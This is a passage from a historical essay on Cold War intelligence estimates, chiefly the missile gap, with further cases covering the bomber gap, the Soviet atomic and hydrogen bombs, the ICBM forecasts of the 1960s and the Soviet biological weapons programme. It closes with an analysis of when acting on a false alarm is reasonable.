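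The agencies knew a good deal about the SS-6 itself. Analysts could work out the missile's range, size and probable warhead from evidence such as the CIA's U-2 photographs of Tyuratam and the tracking of test flights by a radar in Turkey. They could not tell how many missiles Soviet factories were making or where the troops were putting them, because the U-2 never covered most of the likely places. Eisenhower, under pressure from Soviet protests and hoping for arms talks, stopped the flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. He later resumed them, but they ended after the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers on 1 May 1960, during his mission to photograph suspected launch sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya.

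Sherman Kent chaired the board that produced the estimates. In a draft briefing note of February 1961, which survives in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), he wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that his staff would have preferred to give no numbers. They included numbers anyway because they thought the ICBM was too important to leave out.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, claimed to have missiles that the photographs did not show. After Sputnik he bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and in February 1959 he announced that mass production of ICBMs had begun. CIA analysts accepted the claim about mass production as fact in a paper that June. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles was not so important, as long as Americans believed in Soviet power. The bluff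 made some sense, because the Soviet Union was well behind in bombers and was trying to force the Western powers to give way over Berlin. It also helped American generals argue for more missiles.

Some Americans had political or commercial reasons to sustain the alarm over Soviet missiles. In the summer of 1958 Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who hoped to become president, complained to CIA director Allen Dulles that the agency was undercounting Soviet ICBM tests. The CIA had counted six. Symington's informant, Thomas Lanphier, worked for Convair, the company that made the Atlas missile. A committee under an Air Force colonel investigated and found nothing to support Lanphier, whose sources may have been including tests of shorter-range missiles.

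Lanphier did have one good argument. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use, so a country that had carried out six could hardly be about to deploy 100 missiles. He concluded that the count of tests was wrong, but over the following months Dulles and his staff reluctantly came to see that the error was in the deployment forecast.

Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap because the forecasts of Soviet bombers had been wrong. When Symington came to see him that August, Eisenhower did not mention the U-2 or the radar in Turkey, which were secret, and could only say that Symington's informants did not know everything. In October 1960 John F. Kennedy, by then the Democratic candidate, still said on television that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Thielmann thinks Kennedy consistently misdescribed the trend, but points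 out that the intelligence agencies had given him numbers that were too high.

Experts outside the government had worse information than they realised. The CIA stopped sending the national intelligence estimates to contractors, so after 1958 RAND, where Ellsberg worked, got almost all of its estimates from its sponsor, the Air Force. According to Kaplan, most RAND analysts therefore didn't know that the official numbers had fallen or that the Army and Navy had dissented. They tested their conclusions against what they took to be cautious assumptions, such as an attack with 150 Soviet ICBMs, when some agencies were predicting only 50.

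RAND's Albert Wohlstetter argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959 that the important question was how much of the American force would survive a surprise attack, and that comparing the numbers of missiles on each side was a mistake. This was a better question than Symington's, but the answer still depended on how many missiles the Soviets could fire.

In an interview with The Real News Network, Ellsberg recalled that his colleagues took the gap for granted. They looked down on Eisenhower as an old man who spent his time playing golf. He heard people call the Army and Navy's low estimates treasonous, because they suspected the two services of trying to hold down the Air Force's budget. His colleagues also thought of the Soviet leaders as Hitlers with nuclear weapons, who would build everything they could as fast as they could, so they assumed that if the Soviets were able to build 500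 missiles, they planned to.

### What the agencies forecast

The table below shows how the forecasts changed. The 1957 and 1958 figures are for missiles. From February 1960 the agencies counted mainly launchers with missiles on them, since a missile in a warehouse cannot be fired at short notice. The last column gives the number of launchers CIA analysts later concluded the Soviets had.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Main or CIA figure | Air Force | Army and Navy | Later count |
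|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 | no dissent | no dissent | 4 |
| 1958 | 1961 or 1962 | 500 | no dissent | no dissent | 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of the range | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | low end of the range | 91 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | between the services' figures | about 200 | about 50 | 4 |
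| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |
| September 1961 | that month | 10–25 | about 50 in mid-1961 | no dissent | 4 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 | about 250 | no dissent | 91 |

Accounts of these estimates sometimes differ. Thielmann says that in late 1957 the CIA predicted 100 ICBMs for 1960 and the Air Force predicted 500, but Kaplan says the two did not yet disagree. Kaplan also places the Army and Navy's figure of 50 for mid-1961 in the February 1960 estimate, while Bird and Bird place it in the August one. Kaplan has probably treated the two estimates as one.

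The first large reduction in the estimates came from counting Soviet missile tests. In August 1959 Dulles convened a panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. The year before, the panel had expected the Soviets to carry out another 20 to 30 ICBM tests by July, but they had carried out 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace and was not a crash effort, and the agencies adopted this view in their next estimates.

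They also began estimating what the Soviets probably would build, whereas before they had mostly forecast what the Soviets could build. The new method was better, but they adopted it at the start of an election year. In January 1960, Dulles defended the new figures at a Senate hearing chaired by Lyndon Johnson, who wanted to know why the method had changed. Some senators evidently suspected the administration of changing it to make the gap disappear.

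By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so badly that their estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes. Each service's figures suited its budget. A large Soviet missile force was the Air Force's best argument for a large American one, while the Army and Navy stood to gain if the threat was small. The Army and Navy figures turned out to be the closest, but they were easy to dismiss because of this interest. Naval intelligence also had a poor record, since its chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb.

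The dispute over the estimates made less difference to policy than one might expect. The Soviets would be able to damage most of SAC's bases by mid-1961 on the Air Force's figures, and by the end of that year on the CIA's. Either way, the United States seemed to have about a year to respond. Only the Army and Navy's figures implied that there was no emergency.

In a November 1968 CIA talking paper, Howard Stoertz, who had worked on Soviet affairs for Kent's board, admitted that the agencies had grossly overestimated the Soviet force. He argued that their estimates "contributed to the 'missile gap' crisis, but they did not cause it." He blamed the crisis on the Soviet successes of 1957 and on public comparisons of forecast Soviet forces with American plans. The agencies had not made those comparisons or published their estimates, though the administration and its critics both used them.

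Stoertz was defending his own employer, but the order of events supports his defence as far as the public is concerned. The Gaither committee finished its report before the agencies produced their highest estimate, and Kennedy was still campaigning on the gap after their forecasts had fallen. The defence is weaker for the planners at RAND, who took their numbers from intelligence estimates and based years of analysis on them.

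### Why British forecasts were closer

British analysts forecast the Soviet ICBM force more accurately than American analysts did from much the same raw intelligence, mainly because they started from different assumptions. Nobody in either country could see how many ICBMs the Soviets were deploying, so analysts had to rely on a judgement about what Soviet leaders wanted. Many Americans believed the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy SAC as soon as possible, and calculated how many missiles that would take. Anyone who doubted that aim could infer a much smaller force from the same test flights.

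For most of these years, the British made relatively poor estimates of Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Britain but not the United States. The Soviets were building these missiles in large numbers, and their priorities were hard for anyone to read. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), an estimate since published by the State Department, American analysts admitted that they still had difficulty understanding why the Soviets had built so many missiles aimed at Europe.

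Analysts in both countries also tended to keep their existing views, so their accuracy depended partly on whether those views were right to begin with. The British may therefore have been lucky in their assumptions about ICBMs rather than better forecasters overall. Still, their success shows that the evidence alone did not require a prediction of hundreds of Soviet ICBMs.

### How satellites and a spy settled the question

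To disprove the gap, analysts had to show that missiles were absent from a very large country. In the spring of 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected ICBM sites and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on guided missiles, asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles and calculated that a Soviet force of 500 would need up to 500,000 construction workers. An effort that large should have left traces, but he found none.

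The Air Force replied that the agencies had failed to find the missiles. SAC intelligence officers gave briefings claiming that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barns and medieval monasteries. The CIA rejected such claims, but the estimators had decided, as Stoertz put it in 1968, that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean a lack of deployment. That was reasonable in 1958, when the U-2 had covered little of the Soviet Union, but it became harder to defend as the years passed and nothing turned up.

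Corona, a secret satellite programme that Eisenhower had approved in February 1958, gave the agencies enough coverage. In August 1960, on the fourteenth attempt and after repeated failures, a satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but they covered far more ground. Another mission that December photographed an ICBM site for the first time, and in the summer of 1961 analysts identified two ICBM complexes. They could now see that deployed sites looked much like the test range, and that many of the suspected sites did not.

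The CIA and the British also had a source in Soviet military intelligence, Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, who first met his handlers in April 1961. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM programme was practically non-existent. But he said the Soviets would eventually have many missiles, because their whole economy was working towards it. By then analysts also knew, partly from an accident at Tyuratam the previous October, that the Soviets were testing a second type of ICBM.

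Even so, when the agencies reduced their forecasts in June 1961, they still thought the Soviets might have 50 to 100 launchers. They wrote that they could not tell whether the Soviets had deployed few missiles or had hidden them well. The large cut came on 21 September, when the agencies put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers and did not expect it to grow much in the following months. Only the Air Force dissented from this estimate, NIE 11-8/1-61, which the State Department has published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

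They now thought that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few SS-6s and wait for a better missile, because the SS-6 was powerful and reliable but very cumbersome. Its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and it needed a huge amount of support equipment. This made the rocket that had launched Sputnik and frightened the United States not much use as a weapon. Meanwhile, the Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most within range of Europe.

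Many later writers say that the Soviets had only four ICBMs, and some cite a 1961 estimate, but the estimate of September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25. The American Prospect (1994) reported that a 1961 National Intelligence Estimate had shown four missiles in place. Ellsberg says that an estimate of four changed his view of Soviet aims. He dates it to September 1961 and says that someone at the Pentagon told him about it although he had no clearance.

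The figure of four appears in later documents. In October 1963 the agencies wrote that the Soviets had deployed the SS-6 at one site with four launchers, and Parkinson and Potter used the same number for mid-1960 and mid-1961. Thielmann, using a different count, says only two ICBMs were deployed by the end of 1960. Ellsberg may well have heard in 1961 that the satellites had found hardly any missiles. But he was speaking more than half a century later, and the figures he recalls for earlier that year, about 120 from the CIA and 160 from the State Department, are also higher than those in the June estimate. The Soviets probably did have four SS-6 launchers in the field, but the agencies did not formally estimate that number at the time.

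Ellsberg had learned that the missile gap did not exist, but he could not tell the RAND analysts who had relied on it most heavily. Only a handful of people at RAND had clearance to know about the satellites, and he thought that everyone would lose access if he spread the news.

### How the government told the public

Officials in the new Kennedy administration had begun to doubt the gap months before September. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told WGBH that he and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had decided by February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favour. McNamara said so to reporters at an informal briefing, which embarrassed the White House. Gilpatric may have misremembered the timing, because the agencies were then still forecasting a much larger Soviet force for that summer. But the two men were also looking at existing American forces, including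 the bombers, and these were far stronger than the Soviet Union's.

Four days after the September estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the idea of a missile gap, reported that the government now believed the Soviets had well under 50 ICBMs. Gilpatric made the official announcement on 21 October in a speech to the Business Council at Hot Springs, Virginia. According to *Time*, which printed long excerpts, Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech.

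Gilpatric did not give a number for Soviet missiles, but he said that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. He also told the Soviets that their threats had to be weighed against American nuclear superiority. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), he said that the speech was related to both the Berlin crisis and discussions with the NATO allies. Kennedy had campaigned on American weakness a year earlier, and his government corrected the record when it needed to show strength.

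### What the United States built

The United States was already developing the Atlas and the Polaris, a missile for submarines, before Sputnik, so the missile gap did not start the American missile programme. The programme's pace and scale did change after 1957. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that the government began or accelerated in response to the Soviet launches. The Minuteman, a solid-fuelled ICBM that could be kept ready in an underground silo, went into development in 1958. The Eisenhower administration also decided to put intermediate-range missiles in allied countries as a stopgap until its ICBMs were ready.

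The Air Force spread its bombers over more bases and began to keep some of them in the air. It was less interested in building hardened shelters, though these would also have protected the bombers from a surprise attack. Officers said shelters would cost too much. Kaplan suspects they preferred the other measures because those wore out aircraft and so justified buying new ones.

Kennedy then enlarged the programme, asking Congress in March 1961 for ten more Polaris submarines and twice the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The agencies had not yet corrected their estimates, though his secretary of defense had already told reporters that there was no gap. His officials justified the increase by writing, in a review of the defence budget that the State Department has published, that deterrence depended on being able to strike back after an attack designed to destroy American nuclear forces.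 This was Wohlstetter's argument, and it did not require the Soviets to be ahead.

A missile in a silo or a submarine is much harder to destroy than a bomber on a runway, so a president has less reason to launch it in a hurry. The United States would have had good grounds to replace vulnerable bombers even if every estimate of Soviet missiles had been correct. This justifies building missiles that are hard to destroy, but it doesn't establish how many were needed.

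The build-up continued after the correction of September 1961. In the speech in which Gilpatric said the United States was ahead, he also announced that it was speeding up deliveries of Polaris submarines and had enlarged its capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara rejected both the largest and the smallest forces under discussion, for reasons that also did not depend on a missile gap. He did not want a force big enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. He also rejected a force that could only retaliate against cities, because deterrence might fail and the United States would then need to attack military targets to limit the damage. He thought a small force would also do less to protect American allies.

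Raymond Garthoff, an intelligence official, helped review what the new estimates meant for American plans. By Ellsberg's account, the group asked whether the planned forces were still adequate and found that they were, but nobody asked whether they might now be too large.

In Ellsberg's account, the final number of 1,000 missiles was a political compromise that had little to do with intelligence on Soviet missiles. He says McNamara thought about 400 could annihilate the Soviet Union, but feared that Congress would impeach him if he bought fewer than 1,000. The Air Force had once wanted 10,000 Minutemen and would not willingly go below 1,600. An economist who advised Kennedy also saw the programme as a way to stimulate the economy if a recession threatened.

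A recording from the following year partly fits Ellsberg's story. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) quotes a conversation of 5 December 1962 in which McNamara advised Kennedy to take any reasonable estimate of the nuclear forces required and "double it and buy it," because, he said, the country could not risk having too few. McNamara sounded sincere and was speaking to Kennedy in private, so fear of Congress was probably not his only motive. But he no longer thought the Soviets were ahead. In 1963, as *Time*'s *The Atomic Arsenal* reported, he testified that the Soviets had only a fraction as many ICBMs as the United States and that the American lead in missiles would grow until 1966.

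By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 Polaris launchers on 41 submarines. McNamara gave these totals in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) and said that 400 one-megaton warheads could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He conceded that the force was larger than he had originally planned and larger than the country needed. He said that in 1961 the Soviets had very few ICBMs but could have built many more. He had no evidence that they meant to, but he argued that a defence planner had to prepare for the worst plausible case. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have needed to build so many missiles.

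McNamara's account is fair but incomplete. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies could not forecast the Soviet force beyond mid-1963, and they thought that from then on the Soviets could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year. American missiles ordered in 1961 would be in service well after that, so ordering some extra as a precaution was prudent. But McNamara was speaking as a critic of the arms race he had helped to run, and he left out the role of the Air Force and Congress. Uncertainty about the Soviets can explain why he wanted more than the minimum, but not why he settled on 1,000 Minutemen if he privately thought that 400 would be enough.

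## How often are estimates of a rival wrong, and in which direction?

The fears of a German bomb and of a missile gap were both based on overestimates, and writers who warn against racing tend to choose examples of that kind. *Are you really in a race?* mentions errors in the other direction, but only in one sentence. Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a review of American estimates throughout the Cold War, gives a more mixed picture. For the 1950s alone, he lists underestimates of Soviet military spending, uranium production and (early in the decade) army manpower, and overestimates of submarines, aircraft carriers and fighters. Hardly anyone remembers these errors, probably because none of them had much influence on policy.

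Some forecasts were close. Between 1954 and early 1957, US intelligence agencies expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready in 1960 or 1961, but in the alarm after Sputnik they replaced that date with a much earlier one. Nobody has taken a random sample of such estimates, so there is no reliable error rate, but the well-documented cases include both overestimates and underestimates.

### The bomber gap

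The Soviet air force flew the same ten heavy bombers past the reviewing stand six times at a Moscow air show in July 1955, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). Americans estimated Soviet production rates from the number of bombers they thought they had seen. From 1955 to 1957, US intelligence agencies projected a force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers. The Soviets never had more than 150, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers for refuelling other aircraft. In 1954 the agencies had also forecast 850 tankers by 1959, although the Soviet air force had no experience of refuelling in the air. It ended up with about 70.

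The "bomber gap" caused a public outcry, but the government corrected the mistake fairly quickly. In July 1956, U-2 aircraft photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no new Bison bombers at any of them. The White House could then turn down Air Force requests for extra B-52s. Belfield counts this as another mistaken race and says that the United States built its fleet up to more than 2,500 bombers in response. That number includes the medium-range B-47, which the Air Force had ordered in large numbers before the alarm began, so the alarm can explain only part of the buildup.

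In the same years, the same analysts also made a large error in the opposite direction, badly underestimating the number of Soviet medium bombers that threatened Europe. They expected it to level off at about 700 by 1958, but by 1960 it was more than twice that.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The most famous underestimate concerns the Soviet atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how the forecast became less accurate over time. In October 1946, analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, and the Soviets tested a bomb five days later. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA's analysts gave the mid-1953 date again that September, three days before President Truman announced the test.

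Their most probable date was almost four years late, but their earliest date was less than a year late. Belfield says the Americans expected the Soviets to take a decade, which is closer to General Groves's opinion. In the autumn of 1945, Groves gave three different forecasts in three months, the longest being 15 to 20 years.

The analysts based their estimates mainly on the supply of uranium. The Soviet Union had no high-grade ore, and the United States and Britain had gained control of most of the known supply elsewhere. But in December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium for the Soviets. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced three to five tons a year. Nobody could think of a use for so much pure calcium except in making uranium metal, and the quantity implied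 production of up to 60 tons of uranium a month. A source at the plant supplied shipping papers, and wartime aerial photographs supported the production figures.

The analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys instead. In June 1947 they noted that the calcium seemed to point to two large plutonium reactors, but said the estimated Soviet ore reserves could not support a project of that size. They concluded that the Soviets had probably made too little uranium metal for anything more than a small pilot reactor. In fact the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals. Scepticism may prevent some false alarms, but here it led the analysts to underestimate the Soviet project, because they set aside a frightening report from a well-placed source when it conflicted with what looked like hard data.

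The underestimate also caused haste once the Soviet test revealed it. The test was one of the reasons for NSC 68, a government paper of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. Estimates also erred in the other direction. By August 1950 the CIA credited the Soviets with 25 atomic bombs, but Garthoff notes that they had no stockpile of ready weapons.

### The hydrogen bomb

On 31 January 1950, four months after disclosing the Soviet atomic test, Truman announced that the United States would go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. This time there was a real rival, as Soviet physicists had been working on thermonuclear designs since 1948.

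The American lead over the Soviets was either nine months or three years, depending on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes the CIA's historians, who date the first Soviet thermonuclear weapon to August 1953, nine months after the first American test. But that weapon was a smaller, single-stage design, and the Soviets did not test a two-stage bomb like the American one until November 1955. The device the Americans tested in 1952, however, was the size of a small building, and no aircraft could have carried it.

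Forecasts can also be unclear about which milestone they predict. Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Americans who said in the 1940s that the Soviets were "five years" from a bomb could mean five years from understanding the physics, running a reactor, testing a weapon or having a stockpile. They seemed to agree because they gave the same number.

The Soviet dates show that Truman's advisers were right to think a Soviet hydrogen bomb was possible within a few years, but not that a crash programme was the right response. According to Jervis, opponents of the programme had argued that the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union built the bomb first, and a Soviet test in 1953 or 1955 does not refute that argument.

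### Wohlstetter and the missiles of the 1960s

In 1974 the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter published two articles in *Foreign Policy* questioning whether there was a strategic arms race. He compared American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers with later deployments and found that the forecasts had been too low for much of the 1960s. He also showed that the total number of American strategic weapons had been falling. Exaggerated fears could hardly have been driving the United States to build more if it had underestimated its rival and reduced its own arsenal.

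Garthoff disagreed with the hawks of the 1970s about almost everything, but his figures support Wohlstetter's finding on missile numbers. The table lists these forecasts alongside others from the same agencies and one from a panel of outsiders.

| Forecast of Soviet forces | Made in | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 1955–57 | 700–800 | at most 150, plus 50 tankers | too high |
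| Medium bombers by 1958 | 1954–57 | about 700 | over twice as many by 1960 | too low |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers by mid-1961 | February 1960 | 250, then no growth | 709 by 1964 | too low |
| ICBM launchers by 1969 | October 1963 | 400–700 | 858 | too low |
| ICBM launchers by mid-1970 | October 1964 | 400–700 | 1,371 | too low |
| ICBM launchers by mid-1975 | October 1965 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 | too low |
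| Backfire bombers by 1984 | 1976 (outside panel) | 500 | 235 | too high |

The figure of 1,601 would perhaps have been higher without the arms-control agreement of 1972, which froze the number of launchers. The agencies usually got the next year or two right, because satellites could photograph silos under construction, but they erred on later years, for which they had to guess what Soviet leaders wanted. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* says that the agencies underestimated ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about the same number as they had previously overestimated them. But the Soviet force had grown so much by then that the errors were a far smaller share of it.

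Wohlstetter's critics replied that he had chosen the wrong things to count. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, argued in The New York Review of Books in March 1979 that Soviet threats had rarely turned out worse than the worst case in the estimates. He conceded that American intelligence had significantly underestimated the missile build-up of the late 1960s. His main counter-example was a huge Soviet system to shoot down American missiles, which Pentagon officials warned of for a decade and used to justify putting several separately aimed warheads on each American missile. The Soviets never built such a system. In 1969 the secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, also said that the Soviets were "going for a first strike capability". Part of the evidence was a new Soviet missile that released three warheads, which Pentagon officials wrongly took to be separately aimed. The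 Soviets began testing warheads of that kind only in 1973, five years after the Americans.

The argument continued after the original writers on both sides had died. In Arms Control Today's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019), Gregory Jones, who had prepared many of Wohlstetter's figures, wrote that Wohlstetter's articles had not called for more spending and that Wohlstetter favoured equal reductions on both sides. Paul S. Warnke, whose grandfather had been one of Wohlstetter's opponents, replied that Wohlstetter had picked the measure that suited him. Warnke wrote that the United States had regularly overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and their multiple warheads, and was well ahead in total warheads.

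Warnke is right that the choice of measure matters. Pavel Podvig concluded in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the United States seriously overestimated what the Soviet ICBM force of the 1970s could do. Garthoff adds that in 1980 the Americans still had 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviets' 6,000. Even so, the forecasts of Soviet launchers were wrong for years, and always too low. Wohlstetter had found a real underestimate, but he left out several overestimates.

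The low forecasts also helped cause the next alarm. Garthoff says the unexpected size of the Soviet force made people rethink Soviet leaders' aims. In 1976 the director of the CIA, George Bush, let a panel of outside critics known as Team B write a competing estimate from the same secret data. It described a relentless build-up for fighting and winning a nuclear war. Team B had no evidence of a new Soviet method of finding submarines, and treated that lack of evidence as ominous. It also dismissed the idea that economic problems might restrain Soviet forces, though the Soviet leadership had just cut the growth of military spending. Garthoff thinks almost all of the panel's criticisms were wrong, but says they changed the official estimates very little.

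### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Belfield gives one example in which the frightened state was the Soviet Union. According to Belfield, Moscow assumed in the early 1970s that the United States would cheat on a new treaty against biological weapons, and at least partly for that reason cheated on it itself. Western governments then failed to see how large the Soviet programme had become. If so, Moscow overestimated the threat from its rival, while Western governments underestimated it. The Western mistake is much better documented than the Soviet one.

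*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the Soviet programme to 1928, when no other country had one. The United States built its own during the Second World War, and on 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that he was ending the offensive part. The army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain had proposed a treaty that would ban research and provide for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. Governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The Soviet Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971.

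The United States itself gave Moscow a reason to distrust Nixon's announcement of November 1969. Since 1965 the FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After the announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive work. The CIA and the National Security Council found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

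It is uncertain how much the deception affected the Soviet programme. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas thought the false stories might have encouraged the work, according to a summary of their 2012 history of the programme in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). At the least, Soviet officials seemed to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same. Yet in 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former officials and senior scientists from the programme, and had found no mention of the deception in the Central Committee papers he had seen. Soviet intelligence had also never found a place where the Americans could have been doing such work.

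These two judgements are compatible, since a false belief could have raised the output of one weapon without being the reason for the whole programme. But the evidence for either is thin. The Central Committee papers date from 1986 to 1992, so what they omit is weak evidence of what Soviet leaders were thinking in 1971. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), the documents from the time of the decision are still secret. Most of what is known comes from scientists in the civilian part of the programme, who lacked the clearance to learn why their superiors had ordered it.

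Zilinskas describes another motive. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and leading scientists "played the military card" to get genetic engineering into the country's laboratories. A foreign threat would have helped their case whether or not they believed in it. This motive and the programme's long history before 1969 make the programme a weaker example of fear-driven haste than Belfield suggests.

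The expanded programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and a testing site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight factories were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. American officials had suspected a violation since an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they began to understand the programme's scale only after the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989.

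Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close its illegal weapons programme, but they failed to stop it. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992. The weapons could have reached Europe, China and Alaska, but not the rest of the United States. The potential targets had underestimated the programme for most of two decades.

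### Why the estimates go wrong

Secrecy is an obvious cause of wrong estimates. It hides the rival's work, and it also keeps people in the same government from knowing what their colleagues know. Gordin found that Americans with the most access to secrets tended to make the worst forecasts of the Soviet atomic bomb. Groves was confident that the Soviets would be slow because he knew that the uranium-buying trust he ran controlled 97% of the world's known supply. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, writing for the public in 1946, guessed five years and came closer. Groves was right that uranium would slow the Soviets down, but he did not account for Stalin's readiness to sacrifice everything else to the project, and he seems not to have considered what Soviet spies had taken from his own. The pattern rests on a handful of people, but it is a reason not to assume that those with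 access to secrets make the best forecasts.

When evidence is missing, analysts often assume that a rival will do what their own country would do. Steury partly blames this habit for the forecast that put the Soviet bomb too late. The analysts used the Manhattan Project as their timetable, although the Soviets had German scientists, stolen information and the knowledge that a bomb would work. The tanker forecast rested on a similar assumption, since American bombers relied on refuelling in the air. The low forecasts of medium-range bombers and missiles did too, because American planners treated Europe as secondary to the contest between the two homelands, while Soviet planners faced NATO nuclear forces close to their borders.

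But assuming that a rival is different can be just as misleading. In the mid-1960s, American estimators thought the Soviets would be content with a few hundred ICBMs because that was enough to deter an attack. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, since the United States also wanted to deter an attack and had decided to build more than 1,000. The estimators would have done better to expect the Soviets to behave like Americans.

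A rival may also deceive on purpose, in either direction. The bombers circling over Moscow made the Soviet air force look bigger, and in 1961 Khrushchev told Western reporters that Soviet interceptors could "hit a fly in outer space." Kistiakowsky thought that the Soviets probably boasted about missile defence to hide their weakness in other weapons. They also concealed progress. Gordin suggests that they kept quiet about their 1949 atomic test because they feared an American attack before they had built up a stockpile. Sometimes the rival tells the truth. When Khrushchev said in January 1960 that he had 3.6 million men under arms, the American estimate was 4.3 million. The CIA made the armed services justify their figures, which they often could not do, and the agencies agreed that Khrushchev's number was substantially correct.

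An agency's money and status also affect its estimates. Before the first Soviet atomic test, the US Air Force, which would carry American nuclear weapons, expected a Soviet bomb soon. The Navy, which had reason to fear that nuclear weapons would make it obsolete, expected the Soviets to take a long time. Garthoff thinks the CIA's record was probably the best of any agency, partly because it had the least at stake. But these interests don't explain every error. In 1964 even the Air Force, which had reason to exaggerate, predicted only 600 to 900 Soviet ICBMs by 1970, and the Soviets had 1,371.

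Errors about Soviet intentions were more one-sided than errors about weapons. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* presents a study that found American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far Soviet leaders were deterred from using nuclear weapons. The error went the other way in at least one important case, in 1962, when American agencies wrongly agreed that the Soviets probably would not put long-range missiles in Cuba.

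### When is it reasonable to act on a false alarm?

Some overestimates were deliberate precautions. Garthoff explains that estimators leaned towards the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would bring only "over insurance." A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what follows from that view.

Suppose that failing to respond to a real threat does 10 units of harm and that a needless sprint does 1. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, and assume that sprinting against a real threat always works and does no harm itself. The expected harm is then 10*p* from waiting and 1 − *p* from sprinting, so sprinting is better when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. A government that follows this rule will sprint in response to a threat that has a 10% chance of being real. It will be right to act on each such alarm, even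 though nine out of ten will turn out to be false.

If haste is itself dangerous, so that a needless sprint causes a loss of 5, sprinting is better only when 10*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), which raises the threshold to 1/3. Most alarms near this threshold will still be false, but a 10% chance that the threat is real no longer justifies a sprint. But this leaves out the risk of an accident when the threat is real, which is just as high. If a sprint causes a loss of 5 in either case, the threshold is 1/2.

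A list of false alarms therefore cannot prove that the people who acted on them were foolish. A critic would also have to show that they thought the threat more likely than the evidence warranted, or that they underestimated the harm haste could do. Garthoff criticises the estimators partly for the second mistake. He says they treated Soviet forces as fixed, and hardly considered that the Soviets might build more in response to American weapons bought as insurance.

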